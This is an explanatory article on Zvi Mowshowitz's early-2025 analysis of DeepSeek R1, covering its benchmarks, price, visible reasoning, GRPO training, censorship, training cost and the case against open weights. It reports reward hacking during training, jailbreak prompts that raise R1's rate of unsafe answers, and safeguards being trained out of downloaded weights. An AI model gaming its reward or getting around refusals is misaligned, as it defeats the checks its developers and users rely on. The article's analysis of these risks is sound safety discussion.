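# Zvi Mowshowitz's January 2025 analysis of DeepSeek R1

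## What was R1, and how did it compare with OpenAI's o1?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek is the AI laboratory of the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Zvi Mowshowitz writes long Substack posts about AI, which typically combine dozens of other people's test results and remarks with his own judgement. He wrote four such posts about R1 within about two weeks, after one about its predecessor, V3.

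R1 is a reasoning model, which is a language model given further training so that it writes out a long line of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3, its general-purpose model of December 2024, to reason in the same way. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained in conversation or problem-solving. DeepSeek then published R1's weights, the 671 billion numbers that determine its behaviour, under a licence that lets anyone download, run, change and sell the model. People in the field call such a model open, or open-weights. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and also hid its chain of thought from users.

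The five posts are:

- *DeepSeek v3: The Six Million Dollar Model*, 31 December 2024, on V3. Mowshowitz called it the best open model, plausibly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and below Claude Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic.
- *On DeepSeek's r1*, written in the week of the release, on R1's abilities, its training and the risks of publishing it.
- *DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store*, Monday 27 January 2025, on the success of DeepSeek's app and the fall in technology shares that day.
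- *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, 29 January 2025, which opens with the widely misread figure for V3's training cost.
- *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*, which came next, on OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had copied from its models and on an essay about export controls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### The claim of parity

In the main post, Mowshowitz judged R1 to be "still a notch below o1 in terms of quality of output". He put it further behind o1 Pro, a version of o1 that uses far more computation on each question, and behind o3-mini and o3, which OpenAI had not yet released.

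DeepSeek (2025), in its release announcement, described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The technical paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has a narrower wording: performance comparable to o1 "on reasoning tasks". The qualification matters, because DeepSeek's own scores look rather different once the questions stop being contest problems. These are percentages of correct answers, with V3 alongside to show how much the reasoning training added:

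| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical programming) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

R1 doubled V3's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test and roughly matched o1's. Its 0.6-point lead over o1 is too small to be meaningful, since the test has thirty problems and the gap amounts to about a fifth of one. DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from official reports because access from mainland China was difficult, so the two models may have been tested under somewhat different conditions.

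Several people told Mowshowitz that o1 knew more about the world than R1 did, and he replied that this hadn't yet come up for him. DeepSeek's own figures support them, showing o1 well ahead on SimpleQA. o1 also led by eight points on practical programming, but the researchers expected to narrow that gap because R1 had so far had very little training on software engineering.

So DeepSeek's claim and Mowshowitz's verdict can both be right. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise put R1 on par with o1 "in benchmark performance". Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reported an early consensus that R1 was mostly less capable than o1, but well ahead of nearly every other model on many tasks.

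Mowshowitz treats a model's published benchmark scores as an upper bound on how good it is, and V3's recent results supported this view. V3's headline scores rivalled Claude Sonnet's, but when one developer tested instruction following with 10,000 short prompts, V3 scored 51.7%, about the same as GPT-4o, while Sonnet scored 64.9%.

### Tests by outsiders

Mowshowitz put more trust in small private tests, arguing that no company trains its models to pass them. The most substantial result in the main post came from Karthik Valmeekam, who ran R1 on PlanBench, a test of planning. R1 solved 96.6% of the Blocksworld problems, which involve working out how to rearrange stacks of blocks. It solved 39.8% of the problems in Mystery Blocksworld, a version that keeps the same logic but disguises the vocabulary so familiar phrases don't help. Much of R1's skill evidently depended on recognising the kind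 of problem.

Valmeekam judged these results similar to those of o1-preview, at one twenty-first of the cost. But o1-preview was an early version of o1, and DeepSeek claimed to have matched the finished model. Other favourable reports in the post also lack a comparison with the finished o1. On a personal benchmark, a tester called Xeophon scored R1 at 67% and o1-preview at 58%, though he had run o1-preview only twice. Håvard Ihle gave R1 top marks on his own test, WeirdML, but hadn't tried o1. These results are good evidence that R1 was a real reasoning model, but they provide no evidence that it equalled o1. Within days, Jenia Jitsev reported a less flattering result on AIW, a set of simple word problems, where R1 was about level with Claude Sonnet, well behind o1-preview and ahead of every other open model.

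To compare R1 with o1 itself, Mowshowitz relied on people who had used both. The pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes, usually one of DeepSeek's strongest defenders, agreed that o1 was "clearly substantially ahead". R1 was weaker in long exchanges, where it tended to treat its own earlier words as the user's.

LM Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by votes for the better one. R1 came third overall, level with o1, and first on hard prompts, coding and mathematics. Mowshowitz called the ranking "deeply flawed" because he found it absurd that ChatGPT-4o and two of Google's Gemini models placed above R1, and that two older Gemini models placed above Claude Sonnet. But he said it was "still not nothing", since better models tend to finish above worse ones.

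This is somewhat circular, because experienced users can't learn much from a ranking if they trust it less whenever it contradicts what they already believe. But voters reward answers that please at first sight, and R1 was very good at producing them.

Mowshowitz also tested R1 himself on a puzzle posed by a user called alz zyd. Three people each announce an integer, and the smallest number named by only one person wins; if all three name the same number, the winner is chosen at random. The task is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Another user reported that o1 Pro had failed in three attempts and R1 had succeeded, but R1 failed when Mowshowitz tried it. It made mistakes in its steps, identified them, resorted to trial and error, briefly switched to Chinese and gave a wrong answer. When he pointed out the error, it gave the same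 answer again. Its third attempt was closer, but plainly a guess.

If the numbers must be positive, one solution is for all three players to name 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If your two opponents do this, naming 1 wins when both go higher (probability 1/4) and a third of the time when both also name 1 (1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12), for a total of 1/3. Naming 2 wins when both name 1 (1/4), when both go above 2 (1/16), and a third of the time when both also name 2 (1/48), which also adds up to 1/3. Every other number gives the same total, so no player can do better by changing strategy. R1 had tried exponentially shrinking probabilities, which is the right shape, but by Mowshowitz's account without understanding why, and it got no further.

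The puzzle as worded is flawed, though, because it allows negative integers. One reader of the post suspected that it therefore has no equilibrium. That reader was right, since anyone who names a low enough number is almost certain to win, and three players can't all be almost certain to win. Another reader reported that R1 had solved the puzzle after 197 seconds. Because the results were so mixed, the episode is weak evidence about the limits of R1's ability. It is better evidence about how R1 worked, which was slowly and repetitively, with elementary slips that it then had to catch.

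### What R1 cost

Nobody disputed that R1 was cheap. Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, prices that VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* also lists. A 2,000-token response, including reasoning, cost about $0.0044 from R1 and $0.12 from o1. o1 therefore cost about 27 times as much, which people rounded up to 30.

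Mowshowitz then mistakenly cut the advantage to about tenfold. R1's customers pay for the chain of thought as well as the answer, and he reasoned that a customer who wanted only the answer was paying mostly for text nobody would read. When he asked R1, it estimated that the chain made up 60% to 80% of its tokens. But OpenAI also charged for o1's reasoning. If it had charged only for the answer, perhaps 500 of the 2,000 tokens in the example above, o1 would have cost $0.03 and the advantage would have shrunk to about sevenfold.

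But OpenAI also charged for o1's reasoning, even though customers couldn't see it. A reader pointed this out in the comments, quoting OpenAI's pricing page. When the charges for both models include reasoning, the ratio goes back to 27. The price list doesn't show how many tokens each model uses on the same question. Valmeekam's figure of 21 times accounts for this because it comes from the total cost of a set of problems, though it compares R1 with o1-preview.

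The low price was for DeepSeek's own service, and using it meant sending DeepSeek your data, which Mowshowitz said he wouldn't do with anything he wanted to keep secret. Other firms could host R1 because the weights were public, but one of them, Fireworks, charged $8 per million tokens. At that rate, o1's output cost between seven and eight times as much as R1's.

Price also affects quality here, more than it does for ordinary chatbots. Reasoning models get better answers by using more tokens, so with them, Mowshowitz wrote, "cheaper really can mean better". In DeepSeek's paper, R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 with single attempts and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. For the price of one response from o1, a user could buy 27 from R1.

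### The visible chain of thought

Mowshowitz most liked being able to read R1's chain of thought, which o1 withheld. "Read the chain of thought. Leave the output," he advised, at least for questions where he wanted to think rather than just get an answer. By seeing how the model had reached a conclusion, he could judge how far to rely on it. He could also take a single idea from the reasoning and drop the rest, or see where R1 had misread him and write a better prompt next time, which he found much harder to do with o1. He compared the chain of thought to notes that Hunter S. Thompson sent an editor because he couldn't finish a piece, and that the editor then printed.

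Mowshowitz found the reasoning ordinary, like that of a sensible, well-informed person with no special gift. He suggested, with heavy hedging, that the method might not go much further on extra computing power alone, because a process about to exceed human reasoning should show some sign of it. He added that doing many simple things well might be enough.

R1 wasn't the only model to show its reasoning, but DeepSeek did this before Google. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, and DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed* singled out its visible reasoning steps as the difference from o1. Google released Gemini Flash Thinking, which also displayed its reasoning, in December. In *Don't Panic*, Mowshowitz mistakenly corrected Amodei for crediting DeepSeek with the idea, saying that Google's model had shown its reasoning weeks earlier. Few people had noticed either Google's model or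 the R1 preview.

They noticed in January because DeepSeek put R1 into a free app with no advertisements and a very plain design. One user, Gallabytes, preferred it to OpenAI's app because he could switch to something else while R1 was working and not lose the response. When the app entered the top ten of the American App Store, the investor Olivia Moore put its downloads at about 300,000 a day worldwide, roughly as many as Claude's app had received in the previous month. It then reached first place. Mowshowitz attributed the app's popularity to the price, the quality of the model, the visible reasoning, novelty and the publicity from the panic. He agreed with Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, that a good free app had done more to bring the model to ordinary people than the publication of its weights.

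### The dispute over its fiction

People disagreed more about R1's writing than about anything else about the model. One admirer, Aiamblichus, called it "pretty much 'AGI-level' at writing fiction", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a machine as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Another admirer ranked it among the top 5% of writers, or the top 1% with a good prompt. Leo Abstract, who had his own odd tests of creativity, found it unsettling how far R1 surpassed Claude.

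Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and has published a good deal of fiction, found it "unreadable". He feared that a successor would take most of the market from authors who still aspired to do better, and that nobody could then afford to write what he wanted to read. Mowshowitz agreed. "That's still slop," he wrote, and he compared one story, about a technological singularity, to the work of the world's worst Hollywood hack, who crams in every striking idea and then finds sentences to match. He thought individual sentences could be good, but the whole didn't mean anything when he stopped to think about it.

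The two camps disagreed partly because they were comparing R1's fiction with different things. The admirers were mostly comparing it with the work of other language models, while Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz were comparing it with fiction they would choose to read. Even some readers who disliked the stories agreed that R1 wrote better than other models. One likened the result to the work of a first-year creative writing student trying too hard, but still thought it "leaps and bounds" ahead of other models.

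Aiamblichus replied that a user could prompt R1 into a different style. Mowshowitz conceded on 27 January that nobody yet knew how well it wrote in other styles, because everyone was too busy to find out. DeepSeek's paper cites a win rate of 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 as a sign of strength in writing, but this is limited evidence because another language model judges the test. The researcher known as Davidad predicted that the novelty of R1's style would soon wear off.

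### Second thoughts in 2025

In late May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated version, R1-0528, and Epoch AI published its own measurements of the new model and the original. Mowshowitz quoted them in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (June 2025). The original R1 scored 72% (±3 points) on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, which supports DeepSeek's figure of 71.5%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a harder exam similar to the AIME, it scored 53% (±8 points), compared with 84% for OpenAI's o3. The results he quoted don't include o1, so they don't show how large the "notch" between R1 and o1 was.

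By then Mowshowitz thought that it takes a while to learn how good a model is, and that in January R1's unfamiliar style, its visible reasoning and the general excitement had "made people think r1 was better than it was". People had also compared it with its rivals on the things it did best and overlooked what it couldn't yet do, such as using other software during a task. Petr Baudis, whom he quotes, recalled how eager people had been for any interesting reasoning model from outside OpenAI, and doubted that many of those early enthusiasts still used DeepSeek every day. Mowshowitz had shared some of the enthusiasm. In January he was using R1 for a large share of his own questions and calling it much more fun than its rivals, though he still ranked its answers below o1's.

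## What followed from publishing the weights and the method?

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its training, so other people could copy the method as well as use the model. The method is simple in outline. A language model attempts hard questions with known answers thousands of times, and each round of training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did when it got them right.

### R1-Zero

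The researchers began with R1-Zero. They used a short template to prompt V3's base model to write its reasoning between two tags and then its answer, without showing it any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them by fixed rules. An answer earned an accuracy reward if it matched the known solution or, for a programming problem, passed a set of tests. It also earned a format reward if the reasoning was between the tags, but the program did not score the reasoning itself.

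The researchers avoided using a second neural network to mark answers because a model in long training learns to exploit that network's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, all in the right format, and two are correct. The format reward is the same for all eight, so it cancels out, leaving two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change at each step.

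If only one of the eight were correct, it would score +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight were right, or all wrong, the model would learn nothing from the question. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model of about the same size to predict how well each answer will turn out. GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by not using one.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, according to a later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* (the January version gave a final score of 71.0%). Its answers also grew much longer without instructions to write more. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare early on but became frequent after step 8,000. While solving an equation with nested square roots, one version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment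 I can flag here." The researchers said it was an aha moment for them too.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read, and did poorly on tasks such as writing. To make R1, the researchers went back to the base model and trained it in four stages:

1. They collected a few thousand starter examples by taking correct, readable answers from R1-Zero and having people and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. They trained the base model to imitate these.
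2. They ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance.
3. They had the resulting model answer a large set of questions several times each and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained the base model on the whole collection.
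4. They finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Fixed rules still scored the reasoning problems, while neural networks scored other answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek used the neural judges only for the last 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* similarly explains the order of the stages by saying that a model's reasoning is fragile at first and can tolerate these less reliable rewards only after the earlier stages have strengthened it.

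The revised paper gives scores for each stage. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another language model judges the answers.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| After the starter examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

So the last stage did little for R1's mathematics, but it made the answers far more pleasing.

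### Mowshowitz's reading of the paper

Mowshowitz thought the technique was simple and that DeepSeek, like OpenAI, did simple things well. He quoted Sasha Rush, who had speculated about four ways o1 might work. R1 used the easiest, which Rush called "Guess and Check".

DeepSeek had also tried harder methods, which failed. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but the researchers struggled to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the system that judged the steps. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. Text allows vastly more continuations than a board game, and the researchers couldn't train a good enough model to guide the search. Mowshowitz gave them substantial credit for reporting these failures and wished more companies would report theirs. He also linked to an argument by Lifan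 Yuan that the problems with rewarding steps could be solved.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by the aha moment. He argued that the base model had been trained on countless examples of people checking their work and starting again, so it would naturally use the usual strategies once they earned a reward. The revised paper partly supports him. It acknowledges that V3's training data contained much mathematical reasoning, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek also applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary conversational version. The model therefore didn't need examples of o1-style reasoning in its original training data, though it could still have learned to check its work from ordinary human writing.

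A commentator called 1a3orn pointed out that the January paper said almost nothing about the problems and checking programs used in the reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz agreed, but didn't fault DeepSeek for withholding them. The revision fills in much of this. It lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bugs to fix. It also says the data will be released, but has "xxx" where the address should be.

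Mowshowitz's most serious complaint was that DeepSeek's final stage of training aimed to make R1 helpful and harmless but not honest, the third goal AI companies often name. He feared that this would cause trouble later. The training did cover honesty in part. R1 received no reward for wrong answers to checkable questions, and the instructions for judging helpfulness, printed in the revision, include looking for inaccurate information. This encourages R1 to be correct but gives it no particular reason to admit what it doesn't know.

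He also wrote that R1 "is evaluating itself" in training, and worried about a loop in which each model trains a better one with no natural place for people to step in. The first claim is mostly wrong. Fixed rules scored R1-Zero, though V3 judged some of the later examples and helped train the model that judged helpfulness. But the loop doesn't depend on a model scoring itself, because R1-Zero wrote the starter examples for R1, and R1 can write them for its successors.

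### "v3 implies r1"

Mowshowitz asked Claude what it had cost to turn V3 into R1, and accepted its estimate of perhaps two or three million dollars of computing. He concluded that within a year or two, anyone with a good base model would be able to turn it into a reasoning model quickly and cheaply. He therefore argued, using the phrase "v3 implies r1", that a company that publishes a base model's weights is in effect publishing the reasoning model too, and should judge the risks on that basis.

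The table above contains some of the best evidence for it. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 and rose to 59.0% after training on a few thousand examples. With 800,000 examples it reached 78.1%, nearly R1's final score, before any further reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz cited a test by Alex Dimakis, who used only 17,000 examples and reported beating o1-preview. He later pointed to a reasoning model that a Berkeley team had trained for $450. In *DeepSeek: Panic at the App Store* he quoted Teknium, who had retrained the Hermes model on 5,000 of R1's chains of thought. Hermes learned to backtrack and to use words like "wait", and it could still answer quickly when it didn't need to reason.

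But all of these projects used examples written by a model that could already reason. (The Berkeley team used QwQ, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it didn't need R1.) This is distillation, and it is much easier than discovering the reasoning through trial and error. When DeepSeek tried both methods on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while training on R1's examples brought it to 72.6%.

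Reinforcement learning also needs a strong model to start from. Dibya Ghosh had spent six months on a similar scheme two years earlier, when the available models weren't ready for it. DeepSeek's own early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The published recipe also left out a lot of practical detail. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried GRPO on the same 32-billion-parameter base in early 2025, they got only 30% on AIME 2024. They reached 50% after making several changes, which they published.

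The claim that "v3 implies r1" therefore holds up well for strong base models, which matter most for safety. It became much truer when DeepSeek released R1, because R1 could supply the training examples. If DeepSeek had published V3 and kept R1 private, other people would probably still have built a similar reasoning model, but with more work.

### How far the method would go

How dangerous this is depends on how good such models can become. Teortaxes thought DeepSeek had found the whole recipe and could match o3 within a month if it had enough chips. Mowshowitz wouldn't rule that out, but he doubted it would be so simple. R1's thoughts looked ordinary to him, and he observed that claims of endless scaling tend to be right until they suddenly aren't. He never doubted that more computing power would help, and wrote on 29 January that DeepSeek would have got better results by doing the same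 thing with more of it.

The method kept producing gains. DeepSeek attributed the improvement in its May 2025 update, R1-0528, to more computing power and better algorithms in this stage of training. By its own figures, the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%, and it used nearly twice as many tokens per question. By late 2026, reasoning models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Mowshowitz's narrower doubt was about what computing power alone could achieve, and companies reveal too little about their training to show how much of this progress came from it. Still, R1's thoughts had looked ordinary, and that turned out to be a poor guide to what such reasoning could achieve.

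A more lasting limit was that the method needed a reliable way to mark answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because it couldn't easily check them. In one run with the helpfulness judge, the model's reward kept rising while its results on programming contests fell. Mowshowitz expected models' skill at mathematics and programming to pull further ahead of their skill at everything else.

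### The case against open weights

Mowshowitz argued against publishing powerful models under the heading "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This." A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Those people can train the safeguards out, and nobody knows how to build safeguards that survive this. People can also make the model more capable, for example by teaching it to reason. So a company has to consider everything the model could become once anyone can change it, including people who want to use it for attacks or would set it loose for fun.

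His larger worry applies even if no one intends harm. If everyone has a highly capable AI, people who let theirs run a business or make decisions without interference will outcompete those who hold back. Each person then has a reason to hand over a little more control, and humanity loses control of the future without anyone having chosen it. He argued that spreading power widely empowers humans only while they are the most capable actors, and that it empowers AIs instead if they are more capable.

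Mowshowitz didn't think R1 was capable enough to cause the worst harms, though it did raise the risk of serious but more ordinary ones. He guessed that society would muddle through, partly because OpenAI was about to release stronger models that could help with defence.

DeepSeek's revised paper provides good evidence for the part about safeguards. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of harmful questions when the researchers asked them plainly, and to 85.9% when they added prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With the filter from DeepSeek's own service, the second figure fell to 4.3%. V3, without the filter, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the questions with the added prompts. Most of R1's protection therefore came from the filter. People who download the weights don't get that filter, and the researchers recommend that they build their own.

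### Replies from the defenders of openness

Many defenders of openness think the greater danger is a few companies or governments controlling the most powerful technology ever made. Mowshowitz read the technology analyst Ben Thompson as arguing roughly that nobody can stop the creation of AI smarter than people, so the safest course is to have as many such systems as possible, under nobody's collective control. Mowshowitz replied that this guards against the wrong humans having too much power but ignores the possibility that humans will end up with no power at all.

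That objection is fair if AIs come to act largely on their own. If they remain tools that do what their owners want, Thompson's worry seems more pressing, and Mowshowitz's reply does little to answer it. Roon also objected to the defenders' case, arguing that free weights don't give power to everyone because the people with the most computing power can do the most with them.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that R1 should reassure people who worry about AI. If competitors can copy a leader this quickly, companies have less reason to spend heavily on getting ahead. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising to bring some releases forward and saying that computing power mattered more than ever.

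Others said that restriction was now hopeless. The journalist Joe Weisenthal pointed out that the government could remove DeepSeek's app from the app store but couldn't stop people running the model on their own computers. Mowshowitz responded by quoting a commentator named Gabriel, who argued that a ban on hosting such a model would stop nearly all companies, laboratories and cloud providers, and most individuals. Mowshowitz agreed that the effect would be large, although he didn't want such a law at the time. The law could greatly reduce everyday misuse, but it would do much less to prevent the catastrophes that worried him most, because it wouldn't stop determined people or an AI capable enough to ignore it.

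### DeepSeek's safety commitments

On 27 January Mowshowitz summed up DeepSeek's safety plan as "Yolo". Two days later he noted that DeepSeek had signed a safety commitment organised by CAICT, a research institute backed by the Chinese government. The signatories promised, without being legally bound, to set up safety governance, test their models, study dangers including loss of control, and share the results. Mowshowitz called the commitment a very good sign that agreements were possible, but said that even full compliance wouldn't be nearly enough.

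The long safety report in the revised paper partly keeps the promise on testing. DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 test questions covers discrimination, crime, harm to people and everyday ethics, but no category deals with a model escaping human control.

### Censorship in the service and in the weights

Users of DeepSeek's website soon noticed a different kind of filter. When Divyansh Kaushik asked about Tiananmen Square or the Dalai Lama, R1 began to reason and answer, and then the text vanished. Helen Toner, an expert on Chinese AI policy, inferred that a separate system was removing it. Kevin Xu had run an open version on his own computer and reported no censorship.

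The revised paper describes how such a system works. The service checks each user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of rules and withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation. One rule requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Mowshowitz thought it made sense to censor at this level, because training a model to believe falsehoods could damage its thinking about other things.

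Whether the weights themselves were censored was a separate question from whether DeepSeek's service was. David Finsterwalder reported many refusals from versions with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but those were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so his results don't settle how R1 itself would respond. In his main post, Mowshowitz concluded that the weights contained some bias and that the heavier censorship came from the service. A week later he overstated this, writing that a self-hosted R1 would give a balanced answer on any topic the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 300 censored topics because it had found evasion and propaganda in the model's answers. It published the result as R1 1776, which it could do only because DeepSeek had released the weights.

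## Was the $5.6 million training cost credible?

The $5.6 million figure that alarmed investors in late January was already a month old, and it was for training V3, not R1. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in which DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting the chips for that training. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had spent on each stage and assumed a rent of $2 an hour per chip.

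| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training for conversation and other tasks | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the training took about 1,361 hours, or 57 days. The researchers wrote that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see what difference it makes.) V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early R1 model, and 5,000 chip-hours can't have covered building that model too.

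### Checking the arithmetic

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3's main training, that comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second. This is roughly a third of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and V3's training relied heavily on 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. DeepSeek therefore didn't need a hidden stock of chips to finish in that time.

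This check relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text. Amodei noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives the figure some support, using a standard rule to estimate that about 13.4 trillion tokens would suit a model of V3's size. Its formulas also predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's total.

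*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta had released five months earlier. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3 (30.84 million), on the slightly better H100. But it also uses 11 times as many parameters on every token, since it uses all 405 billion. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so V3's mixture-of-experts design can account for nearly the whole gap. Such designs are hard to train efficiently, and much of DeepSeek's other engineering went into preserving the saving in computation on chips with slower connections.

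Totals of this size have since become less surprising. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released later in 2025.

### What Mowshowitz thought it left out

Mowshowitz accepted the $5.6 million figure as the cost of computing alone. In his 31 December post on V3, he called it "fair, if you exclude non-compute costs, which is standard", and thought the assumed GPU rental price of $2 an hour was if anything too high. In his main post on R1, he wrote that the effective cost was substantially higher, because DeepSeek had needed its own hardware and a lot of custom engineering to get the total so low.

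By 27 January the $5.6 million figure had spread widely, and Mowshowitz wrote that he would keep believing it for the final training run until he saw better evidence against it. He said the full cost was "orders of magnitude more than that". He accepted the figure even though he thought DeepSeek had a strong motive to lie about its costs, and he mocked Teortaxes for suggesting that it never would.

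Two days later, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, he listed what people were overlooking when they treated $5.5 million as the price of creating R1:

- DeepSeek didn't rent its chips. It built its own cluster and tuned the hardware and software to each other.
- Turning V3 into R1 took further computing.
- DeepSeek had to hire engineers, who had to work out how to do all this.
- It also had to assemble the training data.

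Mowshowitz did not go as far as Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, who called the number bogus. DeepSeek had stated what the figure covered, and in his view "we mostly did this to ourselves".

His point about the cluster is weaker than it looks. Amodei put the cost of 50,000 chips of this generation at around $1 billion, or $20,000 each, so 2,048 of them would cost about $41 million. But DeepSeek could keep using the cluster after it finished V3. If the chips last four years, 57 days of use comes to about $1.6 million plus electricity and upkeep, which may well be less than the rent. Owning the chips therefore doesn't make $5.6 million too low an estimate for the run itself. However, a company that wants to build the same cluster needs far more money up front, and one that rents an ordinary cluster would probably need more hours.

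### What DeepSeek spent altogether

Mowshowitz quoted two broader estimates, from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the technology writer Nabeel Qureshi. Both pointed to the V3 report's long author list. Lambert counted 139 technical staff, and Qureshi put the cost of such a team at more than $50 million a year. At the end of that week, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published its own estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which compared the $6 million figure to taking one item from a product's parts list and calling it the cost of the product.

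| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $5.6 million | Rent for the chips in V3's final training |
| Lambert | About $500 million, perhaps over $1 billion | One year of running the whole company |
| Qureshi | Probably over $1 billion | Buying chips, with running costs and staff on top |
| Patel and colleagues | About $1.6 billion | Buying all the servers, with $944 million more to operate them |

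None of the three larger figures is the cost of V3 or R1. DeepSeek shares its chips with its parent, High-Flyer, and according to Patel and colleagues the two companies use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research. How much of the spending to attribute to V3 is a matter of judgement. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Mowshowitz's "orders of magnitude" fits DeepSeek's company-wide spending very well, but as the cost of the two models alone, it would be near the top of that range.

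### The 50,000 chips

A rival claim was that DeepSeek secretly owned 50,000 H100s, which US rules had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Samuel Hammond, an American policy analyst, said that DeepSeek had trained on H100s. Mowshowitz thought Hammond was sincere but probably wrong, because nobody had produced evidence and because a detailed outside reconstruction of V3's computing, which Teortaxes had shared, matched DeepSeek's numbers. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have smuggled chips it couldn't talk about.

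The figure of 50,000 H100s seems to have come from confusing the H100 with Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips it belongs to. Hopper also includes the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia made for China. The H800 has slower connections, and the H20 is less suited to training. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips in total, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Amodei had spoken of 50,000 H100s in interviews, and he corrected this in his essay.

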